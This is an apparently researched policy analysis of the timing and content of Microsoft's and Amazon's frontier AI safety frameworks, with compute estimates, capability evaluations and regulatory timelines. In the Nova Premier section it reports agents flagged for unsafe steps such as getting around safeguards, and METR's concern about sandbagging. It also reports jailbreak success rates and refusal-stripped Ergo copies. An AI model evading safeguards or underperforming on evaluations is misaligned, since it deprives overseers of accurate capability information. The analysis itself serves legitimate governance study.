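That is less than a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP at which version 1 of the framework automatically required screening. The formula is approximate, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 100 to change the conclusion.

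Phi-4 is somewhat more capable than its training compute suggests, because it was trained partly on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. It beat GPT-4o on competition mathematics and on a test of graduate-level science, where it scored 56 percent to GPT-4o's 51. But OpenAI's o1 was already well ahead of both models on such problems, and Phi-4 answered only 3 percent of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39 percent for GPT-4o. None of these results looks like a jump beyond the frontier, which Microsoft requires before it examines a model for dangerous capabilities.

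Microsoft's general reviews already covered every Phi release, so a new policy for the most advanced models would have added little.

Microsoft released Phi-4-mini and a related model that also handles images and speech on 26 February 2025, eighteen days after the framework. This release fits the predicted timing best. Phi-4-mini had 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/900 of the trigger, so it was much too weak to have been the reason for the framework.

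### MAI-1 arrived late

MAI-1 is a better candidate. In March 2025, a month after Microsoft published the framework, The Information reported that Microsoft AI had finished training a family of in-house models that performed nearly as well as the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models on common benchmarks. If the report was accurate, Microsoft had models close to the frontier while it was completing the framework. It would have been optimising them for frontier capabilities, which was enough to require screening regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

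This is the best evidence for the rival explanation, but it also raises a problem of timing. Microsoft's screening is supposed to start during pre-training. Models finished by early March had probably been in training for some time before 8 February, and The Information had described a large training project the previous May. If Microsoft wrote the framework because it needed rules for these models, it probably did so after screening should have started.

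The public saw nothing from this work until 28 August 2025, when Microsoft AI began public testing of MAI-1-preview. Microsoft called it the first foundation model the division had trained from start to finish. (MAI-DS-R1, which Microsoft had released that spring, was the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model with further training by Microsoft.) It is unclear whether MAI-1-preview was the 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier reports. CNBC reported that MAI-1-preview ranked thirteenth for text on LMArena, a website where users compare models' answers, so it was well behind the frontier.

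Its compute is hard to estimate, because Microsoft did not publish the number of parameters in use at a time, the number of tokens or the length of the run. It did say how many chips it used. A reference page on the model, *MAI-1*, quotes the figure as about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors for pre-training and later training together. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use, and a large training run does well to achieve 40 percent of that. On those assumptions:

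15,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP a day

At that rate, MAI-1-preview would have needed more than six months of uninterrupted training to reach 10^26 FLOP. Allowing for lower efficiency, a run of one to three months would have used between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate could be several times too high or too low, but MAI-1-preview probably stayed below the trigger.

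Defenders of the rival explanation could fairly reply that a gap of more than six months proves little, because a framework has to be ready before training rather than before release. But this makes their prediction much weaker. Microsoft AI existed from March 2024 and released its first large model in August 2025, and a framework published at almost any point in those seventeen months would fit a need for rules about MAI-1. That need therefore cannot explain why Microsoft published its framework the weekend before the Paris summit.

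### The contract with OpenAI

In February 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also limited its freedom to build frontier models. Microsoft could not independently pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of valuable work. Fortune reported that this restriction ran until 2030 and that the contract also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train, measured in FLOP. Neither company has published the cap.

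Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025 that lets Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. It kept a compute limit only on AGI that Microsoft develops with OpenAI's intellectual property, and the companies described that limit as far above the size of any system then used to train a leading model. Nine days later, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team within Microsoft AI.

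Microsoft published rules for its most advanced models almost nine months before its main partner agreed to let it build the most ambitious ones. If Microsoft's model plans had determined the date, late 2025 would have been a more natural time to publish. The company revised its framework in February 2026, three months after Suleyman announced the team, and its model plans fit the timing of that revision better than the timing of version 1.

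The old contract does not rule out the model explanation altogether. It restricted work on AGI and very large models, but Microsoft could still train MAI-1-preview under it, and a model can help with a cyberattack without being close to AGI. Microsoft may also have expected the restriction to end and prepared for that. But if Fortune was right about the cap, it is less likely that a huge model was about to arrive. The cap may even have been below 10^26 FLOP, in which case Microsoft could not have reached its own compute trigger without breaking the contract.

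### The models of 2026

Microsoft AI's output grew quickly after the new agreement. On 2 June 2026, it released seven models, a launch Suleyman described in Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine*. The company offered the flagship, the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, first to selected customers. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) presented it as a step toward "Humanist Superintelligence", Microsoft's name for very capable AI that stays under human control.

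However, MAI-Thinking-1 is a medium-sized model. Its main pre-training run used about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a further stage on 3.55 trillion tokens brought the total to about 7 × 10^24. That is only 7 percent of the original trigger. Microsoft AI wrote that the model "does not lead the field". It scored 84 percent on a graduate-level science test, compared with 93 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and 46 percent on a test of command-line tasks, compared with 75 for GPT-5.4.

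Microsoft AI (2026) announced a much larger model, MAI-Base-2, on 15 October. It is a base model, which has only been pre-trained and which developers train further to make an assistant or agent. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report, says the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion at a time. Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and needed a quarter of the compute.

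Microsoft's published figures allow a rough estimate of that compute. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that pre-training took 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, or 608,000 processor-days. Microsoft trained the base model for MAI-Thinking-1, called MAI-Base-1, on 8,192 processors of the same type. It lost 51 hours to interruptions and slowdowns, which it counted as 10 percent of the run, so the run lasted about 510 hours, or 21 days. That comes to about 174,000 processor-days. If Microsoft used its processors equally well both times, then:

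(608,000 ÷ 174,000) × 6.3 × 10^24 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about a fifth of the original trigger of 10^26 FLOP. Microsoft may have become more efficient between the two runs, but it would have needed four to five times as much work from each processor to reach the trigger. The model's size also suggests that training stayed below it. With 80 billion parameters in use, reaching 10^26 FLOP would have taken about 208 trillion training tokens, roughly seven times as many as Microsoft used in the main run for MAI-Base-1.

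| Model | Announced | Estimated training compute | Share of the 10^26 trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 8 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | February 2025 | 1 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.1% |
| MAI-1-preview | August 2025 | Perhaps 1–5 × 10^25 FLOP | Perhaps 10–50% |
| MAI-Base-1 | June 2026 | 7 × 10^24 FLOP | 7% |
| MAI-Base-2 | October 2026 | About 2 × 10^25 FLOP | About 20% |

Twenty months after Microsoft published the trigger, it had probably still not trained a model large enough to meet it. Microsoft had removed the trigger from the framework by then, so the figure is useful here only for comparison. It indicates that in February 2025 Microsoft had in mind a model far larger than any it was about to release.

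MAI-Base-2 should qualify for screening on grounds other than compute, which was never the only criterion. Microsoft was clearly aiming for the frontier when it trained the model, and Suleyman, its head of AI, told staff that it beat a recent OpenAI model. It is less certain that MAI-Base-2 would also have to undergo the deeper assessment. Suleyman's comparison relied on private information about OpenAI's models and measured how well each model predicts patterns in data, and OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-6 Astra. Still, MAI-Base-2 is the first Microsoft model that can reasonably be called the kind the framework was written for.

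### No published rating

Microsoft promised in version 1 to publish risk ratings, but it appears never to have published one for any model. The web edition of its 2026 transparency report contains none, though a case study describes the safeguards on its image generators.

The technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 is the most detailed safety documentation Microsoft has published for one of its large models. Testers tried to talk the model into breaking its rules in more than 2,170 scenarios, each five to ten turns long. Microsoft AI also ran about 9,500 automated attack prompts and compared how often the model and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused dangerous requests, including those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It declared structured tests of dangerous capabilities and of uplift "out of scope for this release".

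The framework's ratings depend on those tests. In Microsoft AI's own results, about 27 percent of the most sophisticated automated attacks succeeded against MAI-Thinking-1, a rate similar to those for the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the same comparison. When that many attacks succeed, it matters a great deal what weapons information the model can provide, and Microsoft did not report testing that.

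Microsoft may not have had to, since the model's benchmark scores suggest that it could have stopped after the first screening. But Microsoft has not published any result from that screening either, so an outsider cannot tell whether it screened the model and found it unremarkable or never screened it.

Other companies publish more about how they apply their frameworks:

- OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra critical for cybersecurity, its first model at that level, after expert-led testing in which the model found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).
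- xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes results on CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, from tests that xAI conducted under its framework.
- Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives the model's scores on tests related to catastrophic risk beside those of its competitors. On ProtocolQA, the test of spotting errors in laboratory procedures, the model scored 93.7 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 77.5.

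These companies were releasing models closer to the frontier than Microsoft's, which explains part of the difference. This explanation is becoming less convincing for cybersecurity. Microsoft released its first cybersecurity model on 27 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's introduces its first agent-powered cybersecurity model* (2026), and released MAI Cyber 2 Flash in November. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats GPT-6 Astra on CyberGymE2E, a cybersecurity benchmark, at less than 2 percent of the cost per task.

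Microsoft built MAI Cyber 2 Flash for defenders, and one benchmark does not show that it is as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra. The two companies also define "critical" differently. But the comparison exposes a weakness in version 1 of Microsoft's framework, which screens models on general abilities such as reasoning and planning. A small model that is excellent at finding software flaws but ordinary at everything else could pass that screening without anyone rating its cyber abilities. Microsoft's customers would learn a good deal from a published rating for MAI Cyber 2 Flash.

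### What Microsoft's models do explain

Microsoft's plans for its own models probably help explain why it wrote a serious framework. It limited the policy to models it develops itself and set a compute trigger that only a model much larger than Phi-4 could reach. Those choices suit a company that expects to build frontier models much better than one that plans to keep selling OpenAI's models and building small ones.

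Suleyman ran the start-up Inflection AI until March 2024, when Microsoft hired him and most of his staff to create Microsoft AI. Microsoft and Inflection both signed the Seoul commitments two months later. Microsoft published its framework on time, but Inflection, which had lost the team that trained its large models and was turning to business software, never published one. This fits the idea that companies keep their promise to publish a framework when they expect to need one, but the comparison can't settle the matter because Inflection was also far smaller and had less of a reputation to protect.

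Microsoft's model plans do much less to explain why it published its framework in February 2025. The Phi models around that date were tiny, MAI-1-preview was more than six months away, and the contract with OpenAI still restricted more ambitious work. The unreleased models that The Information described could have justified a framework at any time from mid-2024. Microsoft's plans also wouldn't explain why the other companies rushed to publish in early February.

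Microsoft's own account also suggests that its models don't explain the timing, since it traces the framework to the Seoul commitments. The company may have left MAI out of that account to avoid drawing attention to a project that competed with OpenAI, its most important partner. But the Seoul commitments required the framework by 8 February, and no model that Microsoft released in 2025 required it by then.

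## Whether Nova explains Amazon's timing

Amazon had a stronger in-house model programme than Microsoft in early 2025, so in-house models are a more plausible reason for Amazon's framework than for Microsoft's. Microsoft was offering its small Phi models and had not yet released a large model it had trained itself. When the Paris summit opened, Amazon had been selling its new Nova family of models for ten weeks and was training a larger model.

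Amazon announced the first Nova models at re:Invent, the annual conference of its cloud business. Micro, Lite and Pro produce text, Canvas makes images and Reel makes video. At the same event, Amazon promised a more capable text model, Nova Premier, for early 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2024 | Amazon announces the first Nova models and promises Premier |
| About 9 February 2025 | Amazon publishes its framework |
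| 30 April 2025 | Amazon releases Premier, with brief safety verdicts |
| July 2025 | Amazon researchers publish Premier's risk scores |
| December 2025 | Amazon releases Nova 2.0 Lite |
| 27 January 2026 | Amazon researchers publish Nova 2.0 Lite's risk scores |
| July 2026 | News that Amazon is winding down most Nova models |
| 1 December 2026 | Amazon releases Ergo, a model anyone can download |

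### A framework between two launches

Amazon published its framework 68 days after the first Nova launch and 80 days before the second. If Nova had made a framework necessary, the obvious time to publish it would have been with the first models. The day after that launch, Amazon published a long account of its safety work, which described more than 300 attack techniques, filters on prompts and answers, and help from outside specialists in CBRN risks, but Amazon named no test result there that would have stopped the launch. It was evidently willing to release Nova Pro after a general responsible-AI review.

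Amazon didn't mention the Seoul commitments in that account either, although their deadline was only ten weeks away. It cited its 2023 White House promise instead. This is slight evidence against the summit explanation, since the Nova team apparently wasn't thinking much about the Seoul promise that December.

A defender of the model explanation could reply that the first Nova models were too weak to need a framework, but Premier did need one. Amazon had to set thresholds before it could judge Premier against them, and outside reviewers needed time to examine the results. The 80 days between the framework and Premier are about enough for that work, and Amazon may have expected a shorter gap when it promised Premier for early 2025.

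Microsoft's models offer no comparable match. But a need for rules before Premier's release would fit many dates, not just the weekend before the summit. There were 148 days between the two launches. If Amazon had picked one at random, the chance of landing in the first ten days of February would have been:

10 ÷ 148 ≈ 6.8%

That estimate is a little too low if Nova set the timing, because a framework published in mid-April would have come too late to guide Premier's tests. If only January and February were realistic, the chance of a coincidence rises to 10 ÷ 59, or about 17 percent. That is quite possible for one company, but a coincidence is much harder to accept when Meta, G42, Cohere and Microsoft all published in the same few days.

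Progress in testing may also have helped. In 2023, Amazon objected that scientists had no agreed way to measure dangerous capabilities. Between March and November 2024, other researchers published five of the main benchmarks that Amazon later used on Premier. These benchmarks made a framework much easier to apply in early 2025 than it would have been a year earlier, though they did not settle Amazon's objections.

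### How close Premier was to the frontier

In its launch report, Amazon (2025) compared Premier with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude's extended reasoning mode turned off. Premier scored 57 percent on a graduate-level science test, against 68 for Claude and 71 for GPT-4.5. Microsoft's small Phi-4 had scored 56 on such questions. Amazon's programme was larger and broader than Microsoft's, but it did not have a clear lead on every test. On a benchmark of real software repairs, Premier scored 42 percent, compared with 38 for GPT-4.5 and 62 for Claude. Premier beat both on some tests of reading documents and counting objects in pictures.

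Premier was therefore near the frontier but mostly behind it. Amazon called the model "frontier-scale" and tested it against all three thresholds in its framework, even though it could have argued that Premier fell short of the Seoul definition of frontier AI. This suggests Amazon saw Premier as the kind of model the framework was for.

### Premier's tests for CBRN weapons

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi et al., 2025) reported the tests in detail. All seven authors worked on responsible AI for Nova. Two outside organisations reviewed parts of their work: Nemesys Insights for CBRN weapons and METR for automated AI research.

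The researchers began with four benchmarks. Two came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, with 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. ProtocolQA, the test on faulty laboratory procedures, supplied 108 more questions. BioLP-bench has 800 samples drawn from 11 procedures. The model has to find and correct the mistake in its own words, and another language model grades its answers.

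The table gives results for Premier and its predecessor, Nova Pro. It also includes Nova 2.0 Lite and two more sets of scores from the later paper by Krishna and colleagues.

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench | 10% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |
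| Cybench, without hints | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Cybench, with hints | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

Compared with Nova Pro, Amazon's older model, Premier improved little on knowledge and much more on procedures. The gain on procedures matters more for the CBRN threshold, since a novice can look up facts but may not know why an experiment has failed. However, Nova Pro was the only model the researchers compared with Premier test by test. They also said Premier's WMDP scores were typical of frontier models, but the range they gave for those models, 40 to 90 percent, is too wide to be informative. The comparison with Nova Pro shows how fast Nova was improving, but it doesn't measure uplift, which depends on what people could already do with search engines and other companies' models.

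Nemesys then put 120 questions to Premier, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts scored each answer. The paper calls the scoring "blind", which usually means that the experts didn't know each other's marks or which model had produced the answer. Premier refused 17 percent of the questions, partly deflected another 18 percent and answered the remaining 78 questions directly. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for risk, where a lower score is safer.

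The experts had said the model should definitely not answer 44 of those 78 questions. Krishna and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 61 percent, which implies that the experts had put about 72 of the 120 questions in that category. Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to reach the threshold for biological threats.

That finding is consistent with the verdict that Premier was below the CBRN threshold, but the study could not firmly establish that verdict. Nemesys called its analysis exploratory. The study covered only biology, and it could not measure uplift because it had no comparison group working without the model. Amazon had also hired Deloitte to test knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the Gomes Group to look for chemical weaknesses, and Nemesys to examine threats to nuclear facilities. Amazon's launch report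 gives no results from that work.

The researchers also did not name a score at which Premier would have failed, so readers can see that the model improved but not how close it came to failing. Amazon's framework requires new safeguards only at the threshold, so the high failure rate had no set consequence. The researchers describe no change to Premier in response, though they promised more rigorous studies of later models.

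### Premier's tests for cyberattacks

The researchers tested cyberattack ability with question sets on security and 40 practical challenges from Cybench, in which a model has to break into a practice system or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. Premier scored higher than Nova Pro on the security questions but did not solve more of the challenges. Premier solved one of the 40 challenges without hints (2.5 percent) and three with hints (7.5 percent).

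Amazon's own security staff then tried to get Premier to find flaws in old versions of open-source software and to write malware that would escape detection. They judged that Premier met the framework's requirements. The paper gives no figures for these tests, and no outside organisation reviewed them, so the cyber verdict depends on Amazon's word more than the other two verdicts do.

Another problem is that Premier's low scores may have measured its safeguards as well as its abilities. The researchers described six challenges. Premier completed one, and content filters blocked it before it could finish another. For several of the rest, the researchers suggested that safety training was probably holding the model back, rather than a lack of technical knowledge. They may have overestimated Premier's abilities, since a model that stops halfway through an attack often doesn't know how to continue.

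Under Amazon's framework, capability evaluations are supposed to measure a model's abilities independently of its safeguards. To find out how dangerous Premier could be, testers would have needed to switch off the filters and train away the refusals, as an attacker with a stolen copy might. Krishna and colleagues don't report doing so.

### Premier's tests for AI research

For automated AI research, Premier attempted tasks from RE-Bench, which gives a model an open-ended machine learning job, limited computing power and a way to check its work. In one task, it had to repair a damaged language model. It worked out much of the hidden design from error messages, then submitted a version that crashed. In another, it rebuilt a small model using only a short list of permitted operations and got it running, but didn't improve its performance.

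METR read the full records for six tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or was much worse than the reference solution. It concluded that Premier was below the threshold and that better prompting or modest further training probably wouldn't change this.

Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of a model worked together or competed on a complex project. Other AI models checked the agents' conduct for unsafe steps, such as getting around a safeguard, and flagged 32.2 percent of the Premier agents and 17.4 percent of the Nova Pro agents. Amazon's researchers attributed Premier's higher rate to its more complex behaviour and decided that none of it crossed a threshold. They may be right, but the simulations are better evidence of how carefully the model behaves than of whether it could replace a research laboratory.

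METR noticed that filters had been running during the simulations and recommended repeating some of the simulations with the filters off. It wanted to rule out sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability. The concern is fair, but the conclusion on AI research is still the safest of the three, because the threshold requires a model to automate all of frontier AI development and Premier could not reliably finish single engineering tasks.

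### A better study for Nova 2.0 Lite

According to an Amazon technical report, the Nova 2 family consists of Lite, Pro, Omni (which handles text, images, video and sound) and Sonic (which handles speech). Lite became generally available first, and Krishna and colleagues published its evaluation in January 2026.

The CBRN work was much stronger this time. In an uplift study by Nemesys with nearly 800 participants, the model fell below the overall threshold. The study also found that the model gave meaningful help with radiological attack planning, which led Amazon to strengthen its filters and monitoring. The researchers did not publish the size of that effect or the number of participants who worked without the model, so outsiders cannot judge how close the model came to the threshold.

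The researchers also added the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers difficult laboratory problems. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29 percent and Premier scored 30 percent, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent. The test is written, and neither model could do the physical work of a laboratory. Even so, Premier beat the experts' average on a test that its own evaluation had not included, and the researchers didn't discuss what this meant for the earlier verdict.

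On Cybench, Nova 2.0 Lite solved four challenges without hints and Premier had solved one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Amazon's testers also tried the model on Hack The Box, a training platform with realistic company networks. They let it work alone, then gave it extra context, then had a person work alongside it. They found a small improvement in cloud security tasks and concluded that the model would not enable moderately skilled people to find and exploit valuable new flaws. Again, no outside organisation reviewed the cyber results.

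METR based its opinion mainly on transcripts and scores from Amazon. Amazon also gave METR information to rule out a serious failure to draw out the model's abilities, which partly addressed its earlier concern about filters.

Both models were available to the public before Amazon published their detailed scores. Amazon gave its three verdicts on Premier at launch, each in a paragraph with no risk scores, and published the scores more than two months later. It published Nova 2.0 Lite's scores about eight weeks after that model's release. The Premier verdicts probably satisfied Amazon's promise to publish evaluation information at launch, but nobody outside the company could check them when the information would have been most useful.

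### From Nova to Ergo

Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, reported on 30 July that Amazon was phasing out the Nova models Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas. It would still support them for existing customers, but they were no longer a priority. Amazon had already closed its AGI Lab and cut jobs. The remaining effort went to Frontier Model Research, a group under Pieter Abbeel, who had joined Amazon from the robotics start-up Covariant in 2024.

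That group released Ergo, an open-weights text model for programming and office work, at re:Invent on 1 December 2026. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them at a time. Peter DeSantis, the Amazon executive who introduced it, said that customers wanted control over their AI and worried about depending on Chinese open models (Mzekandaba 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*).

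Ergo's distance from the frontier varies widely by test. Amazon (2026) reports that it scored 74.2 percent on the programming benchmark DeepSWE, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2). It also narrowly beat both models on AutomationBench-AA, a test of professional work. But it scored only 31.5 percent on FrontierSWE v2, another programming benchmark, where GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5, and 21.3 percent on a test of scientific computing, where GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9. Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri said that the model "keeps them in the model game" without overtaking anyone (Herrera, 2026, *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*).

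Amazon calls Ergo a frontier open-weights model, so it would struggle to argue that its framework for frontier models doesn't apply. Four days after the release, it is still unclear whether Amazon evaluated Ergo against the framework's three thresholds. The benchmarks in its announcement cover programming, science, machine learning and professional work, but include none of the CBRN tests it used on Nova. Amazon may have tested for CBRN risks and left the results out of the announcement's benchmarks, or it may publish them later, as it did with both Nova models.

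### Which safeguards survive a download

A delay in publishing results matters more for Ergo than it did for Nova, because Amazon cannot withdraw an open model after releasing it. Most of the safeguards it used for Nova depend on customers running the model on Amazon's servers.

| Safeguard | What happens once someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Filters on prompts and answers | They are separate from the model, so the user can leave them out |
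| Monitoring and account bans | Amazon cannot see the user's prompts or cut off access |
| Training the model to refuse | It stays in the weights until someone retrains or edits them |
| Later safety fixes | They do not reach copies that people already have |
| Protection against theft | It no longer serves a purpose for the published weights |
| Removing dangerous training data | It still limits what the model knows, though a user can add the missing material |

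KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reported one day after the release that versions of Ergo altered to bypass its refusals were already circulating on Hugging Face, the site where Amazon had published the model. Amazon's licence forbids such changes, which may deter businesses but is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime.

Ergo's size gives some protection. The smallest official version is 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight of the latest data-centre processors, depending on the type. A lone amateur can't run that at home, but a well-funded group can rent the equipment. A single host could also offer an altered copy to many people online.

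Amazon's standard for adequate safeguards is that malicious actors can't reliably draw out the capability. This standard would be very hard to meet for an open model above a threshold, so an open model has to be safe because it lacks the capability, even after a skilled person has removed its refusals and trained it further. The kind of evidence Amazon published for Premier, some of it gathered with filters running, would not be enough. Amazon also couldn't respond to a worrying result by strengthening filters on its own service, as it did for Nova 2.0 Lite.

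Releasing Ergo was not necessarily dangerous. Other developers' open models outperform it on several benchmarks, so it may add little to what an attacker could already do. A published evaluation could confirm this.

### What Nova leaves to the deadline

Amazon's model builders had the best reason to credit Nova for the framework, but they linked it to the Paris summit. In Premier's launch report, Amazon wrote that it had published the framework at the summit. In July, Krishna and colleagues declared Premier safe to release under "our commitments made at the 2025 Paris AI Safety Summit". The January 2026 paper on Nova 2.0 Lite also links the framework to the summit. Amazon's staff did not write in any of these three documents that Premier had made a framework necessary.

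These statements are useful but limited evidence. "Published at the summit" gives only the occasion, and companies often save announcements for such events. The July wording is stronger evidence because it describes the evaluation as fulfilling a promise. But the July paper confuses Paris with Seoul, as the later paper does, so it may have been written without knowledge of how Amazon's policy staff reached their decision.

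Nova explains Amazon's use of its framework much better than it explains the framework's date. A company that only resold Claude would have had little reason to commission an uplift study with nearly 800 people. But Amazon had its own models to sell, and within a year it had published results for two of them in all three domains. Microsoft, which had no large model on the market until August 2025, appears to have published no rating.

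Nova probably also made Amazon more willing to write a framework, but it did not force the company to adopt thresholds. Amazon had released Nova Pro after testing that included CBRN risks, and Premier was only moderately more capable, so Amazon could have released it in the same way. The Seoul commitments did require thresholds, by the Paris summit, whether or not Premier was ready.

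## Whether coming laws explain the frameworks

The European Union's AI Act was already law in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models were due to apply that August. California's legislature had passed a tougher bill the previous summer, but the governor vetoed it. Large companies start preparing for a law long before it applies, so Microsoft and Amazon may have written their frameworks mainly to get ready to comply, and treated the Paris summit as a convenient occasion to publish them.

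Microsoft's 2025 transparency report gives this explanation some support, because it lists the framework among policies the company wrote while preparing for new laws. If compliance was the main reason, though, the frameworks should have appeared near a legal date and should resemble what lawmakers were asking for.

### The legal calendar in February 2025

Under the AI Act, the developer of a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train must generally test it for "systemic" risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The requirement to have a safety framework comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, not from the Act itself. The Code sets out how a developer can comply with the Act. Signing it is optional, but a company that declines must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means, according to METR's Kodama and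 Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*.

Independent experts published two drafts of the Code in November and December 2024. Under both drafts, signatories would write a "Safety and Security Framework". Microsoft and Amazon could therefore read a draft European rule that called for much the same document they had promised in Seoul.

| Law | Status in February 2025 | What it says about frameworks | Applies from |
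|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Act in force, Code in its second draft | Signatories of the Code write one and give it to the regulator | August 2025, with enforcement planned from August 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Developers would have had to write, follow and publish a safety protocol | Never |
| California's SB 53 | No framework requirement yet | Large developers publish one and follow it | January 2026 |
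| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet passed | Large developers publish a more detailed one than under SB 53 | January 2027 |

None of these dates falls in February 2025. Microsoft published its framework 175 days before the EU's duties for new models began and 540 days before planned enforcement. Developers had until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. One part of the AI Act started to apply on 2 February 2025, six days before Microsoft published, but it banned practices such as social scoring and required companies to train their staff, and did not address severe risks from frontier models.

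Six months is a sensible lead time for a large company, so the EU timetable is consistent with a framework in early 2025, but it is equally consistent with one in April or June. A company writing for the Code alone also had a reason to wait. The experts did not publish a third draft until March or the final Code until July, so a company that published earlier risked having to rewrite its framework within months.

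Companies may have had a reason to publish before the Code was final. A company can cite a framework it already uses when it argues that a draft rule is too demanding or differs from normal practice. This is a plausible motive for publishing in the first half of 2025, but it does not explain why both companies chose the weekend before the Paris summit.

SB 1047 is closer in timing. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill would have required developers of frontier models to create and carry out comprehensive safety and security measures. It covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, they would also have needed outside audits.

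SB 1047 would have taken effect on 1 January 2025, five weeks before the two frameworks appeared, if Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it. He vetoed it on 29 September 2024 because he found it overly burdensome to developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Work on the bill might have left either company with a useful draft, but it put no pressure on anyone to finish during the last 132 days before Microsoft published.

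Newsom then convened experts to recommend a replacement, but they had not reported by February 2025. SB 53 grew partly out of the experts' recommendations, and its framework requirement was added that July. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in mid-2025, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Neither law could have guided a framework published in February, although a well-informed lobbyist might have expected a law like these.

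### Whether the 2025 texts look like compliance documents

The 10^26 FLOP trigger in version 1 of Microsoft's framework came from American policy. The same figure appeared in SB 1047 and in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The EU's figure was ten times lower, and a company preparing for European law would more naturally have chosen that one.

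The choice of risks supports the same conclusion. The Code's first draft listed six: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, loss of control, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Microsoft and Amazon both covered only the first three. Those were already the usual choice among AI developers, so the companies probably took their lists from industry practice rather than from the Code.

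The Code's drafts were still changing, and a careful lawyer might have advised against making commitments about a risk that could disappear from the final text. Discrimination was later dropped from the Code's list of required risks. But the next version of Microsoft's framework shows how the company writes when it has a law in mind.

### Microsoft's revision of February 2026

In the change log of its revised framework, Microsoft describes a "one year update" following the completion of the EU Code, the RAISE Act and SB 53. Microsoft says it aligned the framework's scope and update schedule with regulation.

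| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | Three | Five, but no thresholds for the two new ones | Slightly tighter |
| Models to screen | Those above 10^26 FLOP or expected to have frontier capabilities | Those that frontier AI laws cover | Tighter for some, looser for others |
| Fine-tuned models | No definition of substantial fine-tuning | Screened if fine-tuning uses more than a third of the base model's compute | Tighter |
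| Repeat of the deeper assessment | Every six months | After material changes | Looser |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | Every twelve months | Looser |
| Publishing revisions | "Where appropriate" | Within 30 days, if material | Tighter |

The two new capabilities are loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and harmful manipulation, where a model distorts people's beliefs or behaviour at scale. Both are on the Code's final list of risks. SB 53 also covers models that evade their developers' control, but it doesn't list manipulation, so Microsoft most likely added manipulation because of the EU.

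Microsoft hasn't yet defined low, medium, high or critical levels for either capability. It writes that it is researching how to test for both capabilities and what level of risk to accept. Until it defines the levels, no test result for manipulation can produce a high rating and trigger the associated safeguards. By contrast, the Code's signatories promise, in a passage that METR quotes, to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

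#### Which models Microsoft now screens

The new scope is stricter for large models sold in Europe because it replaces the threshold of 10^26 FLOP with the AI Act's 10^25. MAI-Base-2 probably fell below the old threshold, but it used about twice the compute set by the new one.

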